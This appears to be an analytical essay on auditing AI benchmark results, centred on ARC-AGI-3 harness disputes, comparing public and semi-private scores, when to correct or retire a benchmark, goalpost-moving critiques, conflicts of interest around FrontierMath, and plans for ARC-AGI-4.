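In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan its moves. They also used a higher reasoning effort to rerun every game that had scored below 80 and kept the better result, so luck may have raised the score. Their best result, 98.98%, used two Claude models. Fable 5 replayed games on which Opus 4.8 had done badly.

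A custom harness can still be a real advance. Having a model write and test a program is a general method that could be useful for other work. To find out, the auditor would have to run the unchanged harness on hidden games, and then on tasks unrelated to ARC-AGI-3.

Other comparisons also mix the two sets. In a headline, The Decoder compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, compares its own 99.95% with Opus 5's official 30.16%, although outside developers can normally test only on the public games.

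No simple correction can convert between public and semi-private scores, because it isn't clear which set of games is harder. The April paper describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult for both people and AI. In its testing policy, ARC Prize now states the reverse and expects semi-private scores to be higher. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better, but the gap is less than one standard error. Difficulty may also depend on the model and the harness.

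### A flaw or an advance?

The harness explains part of the rise, but Astra also scored eight times as high as Sol on the hidden, semi-private games in the Standard harness. Neither random play nor a search that uses many actions can produce such a score. Astra probably had not memorised the games either. A model that remembered winning moves would not need much memory of the current game, so it should have done nearly as well in the Standard harness as in the adapter.

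With the adapter at max effort, Astra completed nearly all the levels, and it used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of those it completed. OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

The comparison with people isn't quite even, however. ARC Prize paid testers $5 for each game they solved, regardless of how many actions they used. For a person, trying a key is often quicker than thinking about what it might do. A model can think at length before each move without lowering its score. Astra's lower action count is therefore good evidence that it can learn the games, but weaker evidence that it learns faster than people do.

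Astra's notes help explain why it needed so few moves. ARC Prize found that the model turned each game into a short set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan ahead. Claude Opus 5 had shown something similar in July, translating tasks into algebra and working out equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Such notes may not reflect real understanding, but an auditor can test them by using the written rules to predict the next picture. If the predictions are usually right, the model has understood at least how the game works.

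These results can't rule out training on similar games. A reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, argues that labs saturate such benchmarks by building large collections of similar games, but offers no evidence that OpenAI did this. The idea is plausible, because ARC Prize's own paper warns about models trained on synthetic lookalikes. Such a model could learn habits that work in many small grid games, such as testing each key once and looking for a counter at the edge of the screen. It would then need fewer actions than people seeing the format for the first time. The hidden games' unfamiliar mechanics limit this advantage but don't remove it, since all the games share the same grid, controls and level structure.

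In the ARC-AGI-3 track of the 2026 competition, the top score was 72.56%, from a system running offline. As in the ARC-AGI-2 track, a leak is an unlikely explanation. But entrants build their systems for this benchmark, so the result shows that specialised engineering can achieve a high score on unseen games of this kind. It doesn't show that Astra got its score in the same way.

Evidence from outside the benchmark is mixed. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. That index does not measure how well a model learns new games, so the score could easily stay the same even if Astra had improved at this skill. Astra's wins in the strategy game Slay the Spire 2, described earlier, are more relevant, though top human players still win far more often.

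The results support a real advance in learning the rules of unfamiliar games, but how far the skill extends beyond them is much less certain. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports a similar view from ARC Prize, which called Astra a step change but not proof of general intelligence, because the games are limited in scope and the same action always has the same effect. New games with different controls and a different display would be a better test of this than more games in the current format.

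### What an auditor should ask about a run

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on so many setup choices that a percentage means little without a record of the run. Before comparing two scores, an auditor should ask for at least the following.

| Detail | What to record | Why it matters on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version and reasoning effort | ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort, for lack of time (ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026)). OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6% for Astra, which matches its max-effort run, and the published one gave a higher figure. |
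| Harness | Software version, full prompt and any tools | Around June, ARC Prize changed its standard prompt to invite models to carry notes forward (ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*), so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. |
| State kept | Whether the model keeps its replies, private reasoning and past pictures, and what happens when space runs out | At medium effort, this was worth 60 points to Astra. |
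| Attempts | Number of runs, any reruns, and the rule for choosing between results | ARC Prize reports a single run, while Schema's creators reran weak games and kept the better score. |
| Cost and limits | Total cost, price basis, and limits on spending, tokens and actions | All eight Astra runs in the table above cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's policy, so a model held to that limit would have had less chance to finish. |
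| Task set | Public, semi-private or private, with the number of games and a score for each | Per-game scores show whether a model was slow everywhere or failed completely in some games. |

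## Deciding whether to correct, replace or retire a benchmark

Once an audit has explained a high score, the benchmark's creators can correct the faulty tasks and rescore, publish a new version, write new hidden tasks, change the format, or retire the benchmark. The choice depends on how many tasks are affected, whether a repair would change the rankings, how far below the maximum it would leave the top scores, and how much it would cost.

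| Response | Tasks affected | Rankings | Room at the top | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and rescore | A few, with clear fixes | Change little | Plenty | Expert time |
| Publish a new version | Many, but most are repairable | May change | Enough to justify the work | Expert time and new runs of old models |
| Renew the hidden tasks | Hidden tasks that have leaked or had heavy reuse | Favour systems with exposure | Plenty on fresh tasks | Writing tasks and testing people |
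| Replace the format | Nearly all, because the weakness is in the type of task | Partly reflect practice with the format | Little, even on fresh tasks | A new design and a new human baseline |
| Retire | More than anyone will repair | Mostly noise at the top | None | The end of a long-running record |

Before correcting a whole benchmark, its creators can estimate how much room for improvement the corrected version would leave. Suppose the best model scores 72%, and a sample suggests that a quarter of the answer keys are wrong. If the model matched none of the wrong keys, it already solves 96% of the tasks with correct keys (0.72/0.75), so a corrected benchmark would leave about 4 points to gain.

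Scale AI's repair made SWE-Bench Pro a fairer test, but Claude Opus 5 failed only four of the new version's 642 tasks, so the benchmark can hardly rank the leading models. Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath left more room for scores to rise, at least at first. The correction barely changed the rankings, so people who only wanted to know which model was best did not need it. But it raised every score, which mattered to anyone using the benchmark to judge how much mathematics AI can do.

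How much room for improvement ARC-AGI-3 leaves depends on the harness. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter but 70.3% with the Standard harness, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2%. With 55 games, its 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 could be due to chance, but Gemini's deficit is too large to be. The Standard harness therefore still separates the leading models, though it may now mostly measure how well they take notes.

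A benchmark that no longer distinguishes between the top systems can still be useful for measuring smaller ones. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition.

Testing people may cost less than testing models. ARC Prize tested ARC-AGI-3 on about 500 people at $115 per session, or roughly $57,500 before bonuses if each person attended one session. Its 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra, at six effort levels with each of two harnesses, cost about $358,500 at retail prices. Designing new games also costs money, but for a benchmark like this one, rerunning old models could be the largest expense of a new version.

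### Keeping scores comparable across versions

If an old model scores 50% on version 1 and a new model scores 80% on version 2, the difference could come from the models or the tasks. Creators can separate these effects by running several models on both versions with the same harness. The models should range from weak to strong, because a correction may help strong models most.

Companies often withdraw old models, so creators should keep each model's full answers as well as its scores. They can then re-mark those answers if only the answer key has changed. If some problems have changed, they can still compare models on the rest. In FrontierMath's second version, 203 of the 338 problems are unchanged. Scores on those would show how much of a model's rise in score came from the corrections, although the unchanged problems may be easier than the others.

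Epoch AI puts the version number in the benchmark's name, keeps version 1 available and publishes a dated change log, as on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. The log gives only the number of problems corrected and removed. Epoch could also state how many points each model gained on the corrected problems without revealing any private problems.

ARC Prize keeps results for all three versions of its benchmark on its *Leaderboard* and still runs some new models on the old tests, including *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. It also publishes models' answers to the grid puzzles. Results also need a label when the harness changes.

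### Are the creators moving the goalposts?

When creators replace a benchmark soon after AI has solved it, critics may accuse them of moving the goalposts. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people do this whenever a machine acquires an ability that once seemed uniquely human, by deciding that the ability was merely mechanical. Many did so with chess after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes Hofstadter's argument and adds that GPT-4.5's passing of the Turing test in 2025 barely made the news.

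Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, go further. They argue that, by reasonable standards and without a bias towards human ways of thinking, some AI systems are already generally intelligent, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

The complaint about ARC-AGI is that Chollet introduced it as a test of general intelligence in 2019, AI systems have since scored high on three versions, and ARC Prize is now building a fourth. If every success leads to a harder test, no result could persuade the creators that AI has achieved general intelligence.

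Chollet replies that no single benchmark was ever the goal. In the December 2024 post on o3, ARC Prize said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Each version of the benchmark measures part of the remaining gap between people and AI. ARC Prize published this standard before it released ARC-AGI-2, so it did not invent the standard to explain away later successes.

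*Summits and Goalposts* defends the ARC-AGI series with a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. When a theory runs into trouble, a progressive research programme changes it in ways that lead to new predictions, while a degenerating one only explains the trouble away. The essay argues that ARC-AGI is progressive because each version specifies an ability AI still lacks and provides a way to test for it.

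That defence works only if results can count against the creators, and one already has. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI to need more actions than people, even in games it could win. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer, and ARC Prize acknowledged that its prediction was wrong.

Chollet's end condition is harder to test, because he did not say how hard the creators must look for tasks before they give up. Suppose they write 2,000 puzzles that people find easy, and the best model solves 95% of them. They could build a new benchmark from the 100 it failed. The model would score zero on it at first, and somewhat better on a second try because some of the failures would be bad luck. A low score on a new benchmark can therefore show that a gap exists between people and models without showing how large it is. ARC Prize could address this by publishing the share of candidate tasks that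 the best models had already solved.

The meaning of "easy for people" has also loosened. Early testers solved nearly all the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but the average person scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. A task can count as easy even if most people fail it, because the filter requires only two people to solve it. AI could therefore overtake the typical person and still fall short of the human standard. This seems to be the most serious version of the complaint that the goalposts keep moving, and ARC Prize could answer it by requiring, say, 80% of testers to solve each task.

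ARC-AGI is also better suited to disproving AGI than to confirming it. The Decoder quotes the project team: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." ARC Prize also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. These positions are consistent, and *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* likewise argues that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. Still, without a stopping rule, the creators can always say that the remaining gap is elsewhere.

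### Conflicts of interest

AI companies audit benchmarks that rank their own models. When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, a competitor's model had the highest published score. That gave OpenAI a motive to criticise the benchmark, but others found serious faults too. Datacurve also had a motive, because it makes a competing benchmark. Scale AI did not gain in the same way from finding that its own tasks needed 480 repairs or removals, so its audit is the most convincing support for OpenAI's conclusion.

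OpenAI had a similar interest when it disputed the ARC-AGI-3 harness that month, since GPT-5.6 Sol had scored well below Claude Opus 5. But outsiders could repeat its experiment on the public games by turning on the same two settings. OpenAI's coding audits are harder to check because it has not published its findings for each task.

Benchmark creators have a stake in the scores. An unsolved test attracts entrants, donations and press coverage, so its creators may be slow to fix errors that keep scores low. A dramatic success also brings attention, as when ARC Prize presented o3's results alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at an OpenAI event.

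ARC Prize accepts money and free computing from AI companies. Under its testing policy, it discloses its donors and gives them no access to hidden tasks and no say over results. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company, such as shares or a job offer, take no part in decisions about its models. ARC Prize publishes results within 30 days of a model's release, or of finishing the test if the model is already public, so a sponsor can't hide a poor score.

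Three outside academics, including Melanie Mitchell, review the policy. They don't check individual results, and ARC Prize still chooses which models to test.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI's dispute over FrontierMath shows what can happen without such rules. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on the benchmark; earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only that day that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, according to Fortune (2025). An Epoch contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. The contractor believed that most of them expected the questions and answers to stay private.

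Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said a held-out set would allow independent checks, but that set was not ready. The Decoder reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's reported score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out problems. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3.

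Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and that Epoch would withhold from OpenAI the solutions to 50. Epoch now discloses OpenAI's funding and access on the benchmark's page.

Disclosing OpenAI's access to problems lets readers treat its scores with caution, but only the held-out problems can show whether the access helped. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the held-out and accessible problems did not differ significantly, but with only 53 held-out problems, the comparison could easily miss an advantage of less than about 15 points. OpenAI could also have benefited without training on the problems, for example by using scores on them to choose between versions of a model.

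### Saying in advance what counts as solved

Creators can limit the influence of self-interest, and disputes over whether they have changed the criteria, by stating beforehand what would count as success. In December 2024, ARC Prize committed to running its Grand Prize until an efficient, open-source system scored 85%. Although o3 had just scored 87.5%, it was a closed model and its run had cost far more than the $10,000 limit. Because ARC Prize had set these conditions earlier, it could keep the contest open without adding new ones.

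The commitment did not name a version of the benchmark. The 2025 competition kept the 85% threshold but used ARC-AGI-2, a much harder test. ARC Prize announced the change before the competition began, and no open entry had reached 85% on the old version. Even so, a target should specify the version as well as the score.

ARC Prize should also allow for chance. If the 120 private tasks are like random draws from a larger pool, a system that can solve 80% of such tasks would score at least 85% about one time in ten. With many entrants, one such system could well reach 85% by chance. To be 95% confident that a single system's true rate is above 85%, ARC Prize would need a score of about 91%. Yi-Chia Chen, who won the first Grand Prize according to EconoTimes, barely reached that with 91.25%.

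Conditions help only if a benchmark's creators keep to them. Every GPT-6 Astra run on ARC-AGI-3 went over ARC Prize's $10,000 limit. ARC Prize published the costs, so readers can apply the limit themselves, but it should either enforce the limit or change it.

Whether a benchmark is solved can depend on the test conditions. Commercial models have reached about 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but no one has claimed its $700,000 Grand Prize because competition entries must run offline on limited hardware.

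### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require systems to come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones. In September, ARC Prize was also considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves.

A test of invention could avoid some of the earlier flaws. If a task has many good answers, a model can't pass by memorising one answer key. Varying the task formats would make it harder to train on similar tasks, which was still possible for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize could also decide on the harnesses before the first test, which would prevent another dispute like the one in July. But people will start preparing for the new benchmark early. Case and Danger have already sketched how their search program might be extended to it.

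Grading will be harder because someone has to decide whether an idea is new, and a judge may credit the model with an idea it found in an obscure paper. Lenient judging is a bigger problem when the model gets repeated attempts. If a judge mistakes 5% of routine answers for inventions, a model that submits 20 routine answers has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted, assuming the mistakes are independent.

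ARC Prize could avoid judges by setting problems where a computer measures the result, such as finding a shorter program or a better strategy for a game. But a system might then win by trying huge numbers of variations, the weakness that brute-force search exposed in ARC-AGI-1. A limit on attempts would help, provided it also covered attempts the system makes before it submits an answer.

The human comparison may be the biggest difficulty. Most people do not come up with original ideas on demand in a 90-minute session, so truly inventive tasks may not be easy for them. ARC Prize could make the tasks small enough for ordinary testers, but a good score might then be weak evidence that AI can make major discoveries. Comparing AI with exceptional inventors instead would abandon the principle Chollet used to answer the complaint about moving goalposts.

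ARC Prize will also have to explain how invention differs from what AI can already do. Its organisers cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Many people would call such a proof inventive. If ARC Prize disagrees, it should publish examples of what would count as invention before it tests the first model.
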